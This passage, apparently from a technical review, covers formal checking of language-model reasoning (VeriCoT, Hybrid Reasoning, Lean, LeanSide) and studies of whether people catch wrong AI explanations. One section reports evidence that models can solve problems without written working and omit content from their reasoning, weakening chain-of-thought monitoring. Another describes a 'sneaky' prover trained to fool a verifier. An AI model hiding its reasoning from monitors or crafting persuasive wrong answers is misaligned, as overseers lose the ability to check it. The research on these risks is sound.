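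On BioASQ, the precision was 84.3%, only slightly higher than the model's 81.4% accuracy before any checking. Right answers were only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as wrong ones. Even this small difference could be due to chance, because only about 86 arguments passed, and the accuracy of 86 randomly chosen answers would typically vary by about four percentage points. Failing was almost no evidence that an answer was wrong, since 20% of the failed answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

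The tax-law results lie in between. The error rate was 20% overall and 13% among answers that passed, but only about 56 arguments passed, so the difference could also be partly chance. Five out of six right answers failed, so a lawyer who accepted only answers that passed would lose most of the right ones.

The solver was the same in all three tests, so the difference must come from the questions, the translations and the premises. ProofWriter's sentences are close to logical formulas, and each puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. Research abstracts are harder to translate. The text about connexin, for instance, says the transfer of larger molecules "may be possible". A model that misreads such a passage when answering may misread it the same way when looking for premises, and the premise it finds would then support its wrong answer.

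### Revising an argument until it passes

When an argument fails, VeriCoT can show the model the formulas and errors and prompt it to revise the argument. On ProofWriter, one round of revision raised the pass rate from 45.2% to 60.1% and lowered precision from 94.1% to 90.1%. The share of right answers that passed rose from 56% to 73%, and that of wrong answers from 11% to 23%.

Revision raised the pass rate by 14.9 percentage points, of which right answers accounted for 11.6. About 78% of the additional passes were therefore right, barely above the model's 75.8% accuracy before any check. Someone who needed reliable answers would do better to treat a pass after revision as weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.

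In the other domains, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 points. Precision fell by 1.5 points on tax law and rose by 2 on BioASQ. Accuracy changed by less than two points in all three tests, so revision seems mostly to have produced better arguments for the same answers.

The revised connexin argument shows how a pass can hide a problem. It relies on Cx43, a connexin channel that the source describes as permeable to large molecules. Its formulas include these four statements:

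- Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels.
- Connexin hemichannels pass only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons.
- Large molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.
- Cx43 channels let large molecules through.

If a Cx43 channel exists, these statements can all be true only if no large molecules exist. Z3 found no contradiction because none of the formulas asserts that large molecules exist. The original argument failed because it included that assertion. The revision removed it without resolving the conflict.

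Using the checks as training data gave better results on ProofWriter. Feng and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on arguments that passed the checks, and then trained it to prefer passing arguments to failing ones. The share of its right answers that passed rose from 35% to 44%, while the share of its wrong answers that passed stayed at about 10%. On BioASQ, however, both shares rose by about four points.

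*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards different parts of a response separately during training, because a response can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, or the wrong one despite some valid steps. The method produced average gains of about 2% to 6% over the strongest alternatives on three models.

### Proving only the parts that translate

VeriCoT rejects an argument if a single step fails. Systems that translate a whole problem at once have a similar weakness, since one mistranslated sentence can make the problem unsolvable. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) introduces Hybrid Reasoning, a method that keeps whatever it can prove and ignores the rest.

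They tested it on puzzles with a set of premises and a hypothesis, which in most of the benchmarks can be true, false or uncertain. "Uncertain" is the right answer if the premises settle the matter neither way. The method has three stages:

1. A language model writes a series of derived claims, cites the statements that support each one, and gives a verdict on the hypothesis.
2. For each claim, the system translates the claim and its cited support into first-order logic. A theorem prover called Prover9 checks whether the claim follows. The system drops claims that fail, but doesn't count them against the verdict.
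3. If the verdict is "true" or "false", it stands. If it is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the hypothesis from the premises and the surviving claims, and then tries to prove its negation. The first success determines the new verdict.

Suppose the premises are that Mina is a violinist, every violinist practises daily, and anyone who practises daily improves. The hypothesis is that Mina improves. If the model derives that Mina practises daily but then stops and answers "uncertain", Prover9 can confirm this step and then prove that she improves.

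The third stage targets the most common mistake, which is calling a hypothesis uncertain when it is actually true or false. Across the three benchmarks with three possible answers, the models called 27% of the true hypotheses and 31% of the false ones uncertain. They called only 0.2% of the true ones false and 2.7% of the false ones true. About 93% of the claims they derived passed the check, so the models usually reasoned well but stopped too soon.

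Repair raised recall substantially. The table combines results from five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Precision is the share of verdicts of a given kind that were right. ProverQA's puzzles take six to nine steps to solve. Experts wrote FOLIO's puzzles, which use more natural language.

| Benchmark and verdict | Precision before repair | Precision after | Recall before repair | Recall after |
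|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA, "true" | 88.9% | 81.4% | 55.1% | 81.1% |
| ProverQA, "false" | 93.2% | 94.0% | 47.1% | 66.9% |
| ProverQA, "uncertain" | 49.4% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 88.3% |
| FOLIO, "true" | 88.3% | 87.9% | 81.3% | 89.5% |
| ProofWriter, "true" | 99.4% | 98.9% | 82.1% | 95.5% |

The largest loss of precision was for "true" verdicts on ProverQA, where each of the five models had 70 true hypotheses to judge, 350 in total. Calculating from the percentages, the models gave about 217 "true" verdicts before repair, of which 24 were wrong, and 349 afterwards, of which 65 were wrong. Repair added about 91 right "true" verdicts and 41 wrong ones, but about 69 right "false" verdicts and only three wrong ones.

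The order of the proof attempts probably explains this imbalance. Across all the benchmarks, 41 of the 52 wrong repairs came from contradictory formulas, which can arise when the translator misreads whether "either … or" allows both. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Prover9 could have proved the conclusion either true or false, and the method tries "true" first. Attempting both proofs and leaving the verdict at "uncertain" when both succeed should catch these cases. But it might lower recall, because some correct "true" verdicts may also have come from contradictory formulas.

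When Canoğlu and Qara let unproved claims into the last stage, repair made 89 correct "uncertain" verdicts wrong, compared with 19 when they allowed only proved claims. But the check that decides whether a claim is proved tests it only against the statements it cites, so a claim that follows from a rejected claim still counts as proved. Requiring the cited claims to have passed the check too would fix this.

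A failed check also doesn't show that a claim is wrong. The prover rejected only 2.8% of claims that applied a single "if … then" rule, but over 20% of those that combined several inferences or rephrased a statement. The model's verdict can be wrong even when every claim passes. On ProverQA, it was right only 65% of the time in such cases, compared with 57% when only some claims passed. Canoğlu and Qara suggest using the share of proved claims as a confidence signal. This signal was more informative on ProofWriter, where the corresponding figures were 91% and 66%.

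Averaged over the five models, Hybrid Reasoning was more accurate than translating the whole problem into logic on FOLIO (88.4% vs. 77.5%) and ProverQA (78.8% vs. 71.5%), but slightly less accurate on ProofWriter (96.8% vs. 97.2%). Formalizing only part of an argument seems to help most when the whole is hard to translate. But the method doesn't prove the model's original "true" and "false" verdicts, and the prover determined only 378 of the 4,085 final verdicts (about 9%).

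### Keeping the phrases in English

VANESSA, a 2025 system for checking written reasoning, needs a less detailed translation into logic. Sadeddine and Suchanek adapt it to answer questions directly in *Neuro-Symbolic Logical Reasoning with Textual Entailment*. They argue that if we don't trust a language model to reason logically, we shouldn't trust it to translate into logic either. A conventional parser therefore extracts only the outer structure of each sentence, such as "if", "and" and "or", and leaves the phrases in English. An entailment model then identifies which phrases imply others, and a logical reasoner uses these implications and the extracted structure to work out what follows.

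Their example is about Lisa, "the biggest tomato lover I know", who is also a fan of bread. Anyone who likes bread likes chocolate or cheese, and anyone who likes eating tomatoes hates even the idea of cheese. The question is whether Lisa is fond of chocolate. The proof, slightly condensed, marks which steps rely on the entailment model:

```
Lisa is fond of chocolate.                      [entailment]
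└── Lisa likes chocolate.                       [logic]
    ├── Lisa likes chocolate or cheese.         [logic]
    │   ├── If Lisa likes bread, she likes chocolate or cheese.
    │   └── Lisa likes bread.                   [entailment]
    │       └── Lisa is a fan of bread.
    └── Lisa doesn't like cheese.               [entailment]
        └── Lisa hates even the idea of cheese. [logic]
            ├── If Lisa likes eating tomatoes, she hates
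            │   even the idea of cheese.
            └── Lisa likes eating tomatoes.     [entailment]
                └── Lisa is the biggest tomato lover I know.
```

Sadeddine and Suchanek describe the entailment steps as the only fallible ones, and the system's interface marks them in a different colour so the user can check them. There are four here, all easy to judge. The parser could presumably also misread an ambiguous sentence, but the user can inspect its output.

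VANESSA can also match phrases by their exact wording, with no entailment model. Comparing the two versions shows what flexible matching adds and what it costs:

| Benchmark | Precision, exact matching | Recall, exact matching | Precision, entailment model | Recall, entailment model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 97.6% | 83.3% | 58.6% | 70.8% |
| ProntoQA | 96.8% | 23.6% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
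| FOLIO | 100% | 3.0% | 70.6% | 35.6% |

These figures cover "yes" and "no" answers, and the entailment model is Ministral 3. On ProntoQA, another set of artificial puzzles, using this model quadrupled recall and lowered precision by only four points. On FOLIO, exact matching had perfect precision but rarely gave an answer, and that precision seems to be based on about four answers.

On ProofWriter, the entailment model lowered both precision and recall. The puzzles reuse the same wording, so flexible matching helped little but could still accept false matches. These can also lower recall because VANESSA tries to prove "yes" before "no", so a false proof of "yes" can replace a correct "no". The best matching method therefore depends on how much the wording varies. A system could try exact matching first and use the entailment model only when exact matching finds no proof.

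### A proof about the translation

In all three systems, a solver can certify only the formulas it receives. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct. Mathematical theorems may already be stated in a formal language such as Lean, but everyday claims almost never are.

*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning, uses the term "silent correction" for when a translator turns an invalid step into a true formula, and "error induction" for when it turns a valid step into a false one. In an audit, silent correction lowers precision by letting bad arguments pass, and error induction lowers recall by rejecting good ones. A translator could avoid both errors by turning every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. The solver's verdicts would then always be right, but the formulas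 would be useless as a guide to the reasoning because they would contain nothing of the original argument.

The penguin proof shows how silent correction could happen in everyday language. An obvious translation of "birds can fly" is ∀x (Bird(x) → CanFly(x)), which allows no exceptions, unlike the English sentence. The formula implies that penguins can fly, so a solver would certify the step. The error is now in the premise, because not all birds can fly. A reader would probably object to "all birds can fly" in a list of premises, but might not object if shown only the original sentence.

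*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists related failures, including formulas that claim too much, fit only the common cases, or omit part of the sentence. The formula about birds has the first two problems.

A sentence can also have several reasonable translations. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Every student passed some exam". One translation treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam, another treats "passed some exam" as a single property, and a third defines passing as getting a sufficient grade. All three can be correct, but only the third can represent a student's grade, and the second can't represent which exam a student passed. A valid argument could fail if a later step depends on a detail that the chosen translation leaves out.

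Brunello and colleagues point out that incorrect translations into logic can still produce the right entailment verdict. For example, a translator that swapped "likes" and "hates" throughout Lisa's puzzle could still get a valid proof. The accuracy of VeriCoT or Hybrid Reasoning is therefore only indirect evidence about translation quality.

A program can test whether two formulas are equivalent, but not whether a formula matches what someone meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that only the user knows the intended meaning. VERIMED, a system for medical-device requirements described in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), checks indirectly by translating the same requirement several times independently and testing whether the results agree. Disagreement can reveal an ambiguity that people had missed.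 Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. For example, it could always translate "birds can fly" as a rule without exceptions.

### Valid reasoning that may not explain the answer

If the translation is faithful, every step is valid and the premises are true, the argument supports the answer, but the model may have reached that answer another way. Canoğlu and Qara say they don't assume that the claims their prover accepts reflect the model's internal reasoning.

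VeriCoT prints three arguments before and after revision. Each time, only the argument changed and the answer stayed the same. The model had already given that answer before the revision, so the revised argument can't have caused it.

Written reasoning can more easily diverge from the process behind an answer when a model can solve problems without writing out the working, or can control what its written reasoning includes. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little such control. By December, the UK AI Security Institute found that this was changing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

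*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the institute's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

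A model that can solve a 40-minute problem internally doesn't need to write out a four-step argument about benefits to reach the answer. For questions as short as most in VeriCoT's tests, the steps a current model writes could easily be an explanation composed for the reader. The institute's tests of control explicitly instructed models to omit something, and it gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

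The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

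How much this matters depends on what the audit is for. A valid argument from true premises is enough to establish whether Charlie qualifies for benefits, whatever process produced it. But it doesn't show whether the model will apply the age limit correctly to the next applicant, because the model may have reached the right answer about Charlie by a shortcut that fails for a 20-year-old. Checking that requires knowing how the model reached its answer.

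Hybrid Reasoning partly avoids the problem, because the formal proof determined the final answer for the 378 verdicts that Prover9 changed. In the other 3,707 cases, the language model's own verdict stood, and the claims it wrote may not have been the reason for that verdict.

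## Retrieval guidance in Lean, where the checker is exact

In mathematics, a theorem and everything it depends on can be written in a formal language, so a program can check the whole argument. Mathematicians' favourite tool for this is Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Lean's shared library, Mathlib, at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A new proof can use any of them, so a prover has to find the right facts in Mathlib, as NELLIE does in WorldTree, but Lean's checker is very different from NELLIE's.

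Here is a small theorem in Lean:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) :=
  Even.add hm hn
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It takes two natural numbers *m* and *n*, a proof `hm` that *m* is even, and a proof `hn` that *n* is even. Its conclusion is that *m* + *n* is even. The last line is the proof, which applies the library theorem `Even.add` to `hm` and `hn`.

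### What a badly chosen lemma can do

Suppose a retriever had returned `Odd.add_odd` instead, the theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Its conclusion is the one we need and its wording is similar, so a checker like NELLIE's might accept the match. Lean rejects it because `Odd.add_odd` requires a proof that *m* is odd, but `hm` proves that *m* is even.

Lean's kernel accepts or rejects each proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes it as a small trusted component that has to check every proof. The retriever, the language model and the rest of Lean can all make mistakes without causing Lean to accept a false statement.

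If the kernel never accepts a false proof, precision is 100% however long the search runs. An irrelevant lemma can still lower recall by wasting part of the time limit, but it can't cause a false proof to be accepted. In NELLIE's 2022 ablation, by contrast, retrieved facts more than doubled the number of false proofs.

The kernel can have bugs too, however. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The official kernel accepted it because of a missing check on one kind of definition. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, because of an unrelated bug that the latest version no longer had. The false proof needed a different bug in each program to pass both, so checking with independent kernels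 still gives protection if both are up to date.

Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the bug report. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof of consistency, which assumes that set theory is consistent. A long automated search could in principle find a kernel bug instead of a proof, but Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked.

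### Planning a proof before searching the library

Retrieval in Lean is hard because the useful theorem may share no words with the problem. *LeanSearch v2* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that (*x*ᵖ − 1)/(*x* − 1), with *p* prime, doesn't factor into simpler polynomials with integer coefficients. The classical proof uses a substitution and Eisenstein's criterion. A shorter proof uses three results from distant parts of Mathlib, including the theorem that cyclotomic polynomials never factor in this way. The problem doesn't mention cyclotomic polynomials, so a search for similar wording would probably miss that theorem.

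LeanSearch v2 therefore plans the proof first:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sketches the proof in English. For each step, it writes a query describing a result that ought to exist, without naming any particular lemma.
2. A search engine looks up each query among English descriptions of Mathlib's contents.
3. A second model discards irrelevant results, and may discard all of them.
4. Claude judges whether the library can support the whole sketch. If not, it identifies the steps that failed and revises the plan, up to three times.

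In LeanSearch v2, an empty result is useful because it shows that the plan needs to change. NELLIE, by contrast, always tries to build steps from the closest facts, however poor they are.

Gao and colleagues tested retrieval on 69 theorems that contributors had recently added to Mathlib. Each proof needs between one and eight groups of interchangeable lemmas. The top ten results from LeanSearch v2 covered 46.1% of the groups, 8.1 percentage points more than DIVER's, the strongest competing system that reasons about the query. LeanSearch v2's top ten covered every group for 30% of the theorems, compared with 25% for DIVER.

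A second experiment measured how much this helps a prover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to prove each theorem and could revise a failed proof up to eight times. Only the retriever differed between conditions.

| Retriever | Graduate-level algebra problems solved (of 100) | Mathlib theorems solved (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| LeanStateSearch | 7 | 3 |
| LeanFinder | 12 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2, search engine only | 14 | 5 |
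| INF-X-Retriever | 16 | 5 |
| LeanSearch v2 with planning | 20 | 7 |

With planning, the prover solved five times as many algebra problems as it did without retrieval, and the kernel accepted every added proof. The lead over INF-X-Retriever is only four problems on one test and two on the other, which could be chance. The comparison with LeanFinder and the plain search engine is uneven, because the prover used them only after a failed attempt but had results from the top two retrievers before it started.

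Even with the best retriever, the agent left 80 of the 100 algebra problems unsolved. Gao and colleagues point out that a strong agent can make up for a weak retriever by rewording its queries or proving the missing lemma itself. Current models are much stronger than Sonnet 4.5, so retrieval may help them more by saving work and shortening proofs than by raising recall.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

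Like VeriCoT's solver, the kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

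People would soon notice that mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code for their theorems. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to cover the main theorem would be wrong for about 13% of the 290 papers.

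Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

### LeanSide: checking students' proofs

The same problem affects every step when the input is an ordinary written proof. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks undergraduates' linear algebra proofs, which students can type or photograph. Language models split the proof into small claims and translate each into a Lean statement. The system writes these statements before trying to prove them, to keep them close to what the student wrote. Other model calls then try to prove each statement and combine the proved ones into a proof of the whole result. Finally, LeanSide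 translates the Lean statements and errors back into English.

Experts reviewed 137 proofs that students wrote during the study. Of the 56 that were fully correct, LeanSide marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so its recall was 41/56, or 73%. It passed very few of the 81 faulty or unfinished proofs.

Most of the lost recall came from individual steps that LeanSide couldn't prove. It rejected only 4% of the correct steps it had translated faithfully, but the proofs averaged about eight steps. If mistakes were independent, a 4% error rate per step would lead it to reject 28% of correct eight-step proofs.

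Retrieval contributed to these failures. To respond quickly, LeanSide uses weaker models and gives them a small library of lemmas built around the expected solutions. A student who took an unusual route could write a valid step that no lemma in the library covered. Other failures came from unstated conventions. A student might write *P* = *U*Σ*V* without saying that the letters stand for matrices, and the translator could treat them as numbers.

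Translation errors reduced precision. LeanSide translated 22 of the 117 incorrect steps unfaithfully, compared with 18 of the 1,038 correct ones. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and so multiplied two matrices whose sizes didn't fit. Lean won't accept such a product even in a claim that has yet to be proved. The translator kept revising its code until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's error, so Lean could then verify a step the student hadn't written.

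LeanSide passed only one wrong step among the faithfully translated steps. It had classified that step as a repetition of a known fact, and it doesn't check such repetitions.

### What the students did with the feedback

The user study covered 23 two-hour sessions with students from the course, none of whom knew enough Lean to write a proof. They worked on problems they hadn't tried in LeanSide before and revised their proofs after each round of feedback. Of nearly 90 revisions, 52 made progress, while 25 were unhelpful or took the student in a wrong direction. In most of the others, the student thought LeanSide was mistaken and resubmitted the proof, sometimes with more detail. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether students would have done better with an ordinary chatbot.

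LeanSide showed students its translations in English beside their own steps, and students were good at judging whether the translations were faithful. They agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. In 11 revisions, a student found a mistake by noticing that LeanSide had silently corrected it and verified something different from what they wrote. Students missed three unfaithful translations, mostly because LeanSide had marked those steps green and they were looking at the steps with errors.

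A "verified" mark on the whole proof didn't immediately make unsure students more confident, but their confidence rose once they had compared each translated step with what they meant. Having students make this comparison is a sensible way to use an exact checker, since the kernel can't check whether a translation matches what the student meant.

Lean's error messages were often hard to understand. The experts judged that 61 of 97 messages for single steps explained the mistake as a human collaborator would. Many of the others concerned low-level details that the student had never thought about. A pass could also be uninformative. One student learned from the comments in the Lean code that a step had passed only because both sides of an equation reduced to zero. Another found that the prover had used the proof's final conclusion to justify one of the steps leading to it.

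### When Lean rejects sound mathematics

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean to label training data for checkers that read ordinary mathematical English. For each theorem, a Claude model wrote a proof as a list of English sentences, each paired with a line of Lean code. It got no feedback from Lean, so any mistakes were its own. Lean then ran the code. If a line failed, its sentence and all later ones got the label "incorrect", unless the failure was only a syntax error that a second model could repair.

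The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 labelled correct. Of the 47 labelled incorrect, it found an error in 27 and none in 20. If all its verdicts were right, Lean's passes had a precision of 98% (51/52) and a recall of only 72% (51/71), almost the same recall as LeanSide's. But Claude may have missed some errors, and no human checked its verdicts.

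Many of the rejected proofs had sound mathematics but faulty code. For example, the code might use an automatic tactic on a step it couldn't prove, or apply an equation in the wrong direction. The auditor examined 30 rejected steps from each of four categories of such errors and judged 77% to 93% of the steps in each category sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed every proof whose first error fell into one of these categories, about 36% of those labelled incorrect. Some of the remaining labels are probably wrong, because the auditor also judged 13 of 30 rejected steps sound in each of the two largest categories they kept.

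Even so, the labels were useful for training. A small model trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% for the same model trained on human labels from an earlier dataset. The test proofs came from the same pipeline as the new labels, which favours the first model, but that model also did better on three of four outside benchmarks. Like TreeWise's checker, it checks proofs written in English and can accept a false one, so the kernel's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

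### A proof that can be checked but not read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

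Mathematicians established that the proof was correct within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four points, which come from Buzzard's post:

- The formal statement is right. It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
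- Several kernels accept the proof, including con-leche.

Only the first point depends on people reading mathematics, and they had to read a short statement instead of 17 million lines. Programs handled the other points. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that nanoda checked the full proof in about 28 minutes.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the rewritten proof passed all six kernels he ran. Sernau and colleagues also made a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines. The longer edition is evidently easier to follow, perhaps because a compact proof leaves more for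 the reader to work out.

People read the steps in one of NELLIE's trees to find errors and to learn why the answer is right. In Lean, the kernel finds the errors, but it doesn't help readers learn why a result is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proves outright. It relies on the Lean code for some of the argument. The kernel doesn't check arguments written in English, so mathematicians will have to look for errors in the guide themselves.

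## Whether readers of proofs and explanations catch wrong answers

A readable proof protects people from a wrong answer only if they notice the faulty step. Several experiments have measured how often people notice errors in AI explanations. In the experiments described here, participants saw paragraphs, retrieved passages, lists of steps or diagrams rather than proof trees grounded in a fact corpus, so the results may not apply to a system like NELLIE. The evaluations of Entailer and LeanSide don't show how often readers of such proofs catch wrong answers, because people rated Entailer's proofs only for right answers and LeanSide's students were checking translations of their own work.

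### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool whoever checked them. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. The participants were in five groups of 16, and each group saw different evidence. ChatGPT's explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims, and the table shows people's accuracy separately for claims where the explanation was right and claims where it was wrong.

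| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| One explanation for the claim and one against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. This doesn't show in the overall accuracy, which was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%). People were faster with explanations, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 with passages.

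The group with explanations would have scored higher, about 78%, by agreeing with ChatGPT every time. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, tried to explain why people working with an AI system so rarely do better than either would alone. They argue that an explanation makes such an improvement possible only if it lets people verify the answer. If an AI system highlights a path through a maze, a person can check the path much faster than they could solve the maze. But if a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend, a list of the factors that influenced the prediction doesn't help anyone check it.

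Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination failed to do better, and in the remaining three it did better by just as much without the explanation. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves and proposed their theory to explain results they already knew.

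Checking a proof tree is only partly like checking the path through the maze. Looking up a leaf is quick, but deciding whether a step is valid takes judgement, and a hurried reader could accept the penguin proof. A flaw in a proof also doesn't show that the answer is wrong, just as a highlighted path that runs into a wall doesn't show that the maze has no exit.

### Training models to write solutions people can check

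Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make solutions easier to check through training. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored them. Each round of training had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
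2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for solutions that were right and convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned rewards for solutions that were wrong and convinced the verifier.

The sneaky solutions then became training data for the next verifier. Ideally, the verifier would accept all the helpful prover's solutions, which would all be right, and reject every wrong solution that a similar model could write. The first goal, completeness, is close to perfect recall, and the second, soundness, would give perfect precision.

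Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 contractors judge equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, with 45 seconds for each. The contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements. Training a model only to get the right answer helped it solve more problems, but made the contractors slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. Over the rounds of the game, their accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose until it matched their accuracy on the untrained model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the untrained model but fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The accuracy figures combine right and wrong solutions, so they don't show how often the contractors accepted a wrong one.

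The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot over the rounds. In one solution from a late round, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that covers 400 square feet a gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three. The rest of the reasoning is sound. In a pilot study with ten people, accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, but the participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue may have contributed.

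NELLIE's generator never trains against its checker, but a long search also selects for errors the checker misses. The pilot gives weak evidence that people tend to miss such errors too.

### Finding the faulty step

The main argument for proof trees is that each error is in one place. A reader can check a step without rereading the rest, and can look up the claims at the leaves. The main arguments against them are that a false proof may be more persuasive than a wrong answer without a proof, and that proofs take time to read.

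*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the first argument. GPT-5.4 wrote argument maps, diagrams that connect premises to intermediate conclusions and then to a final one. Some of the 204 participants saw the maps, and the others read the same content as organised text. Each participant worked on either verbal logic puzzles or visual pattern puzzles. They answered each question, saw the explanation and could then change their answer. For 5 of the 15 questions, the explanation supported a wrong answer.

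On the word puzzles, people with maps followed wrong explanations 14 percentage points less often than people with text, and reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation 13 points more often. These benefits came from the hard puzzles, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. On the visual puzzles, people with maps reached the right answer despite a wrong explanation 23 points less often, and rejected right explanations 19 points more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps were too detached from the pictures people had to inspect.

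School science questions are mostly verbal, so the result for word puzzles is more relevant to NELLIE. But a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check it, whereas checking a science proof may require outside knowledge, such as which birds can't fly. The benefit also seemed concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking. People with maps spent no more time on the word puzzles than people with text, but they found the puzzles more demanding and were less satisfied.

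Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested 125 undergraduates on solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, in one of four formats:

| Format | Correct verdicts on the solution | Faulty steps identified |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
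| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The verdicts are hard to interpret, since a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. Whether students identified the faulty step is a better measure, and they did so more often with all three interactive formats. However, these formats also added colours, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the solution. The three didn't differ significantly in verdict accuracy, so the graph itself may not have caused the improvement. The paper also prints the same test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and response times, so at least two of the three are probably misprints.

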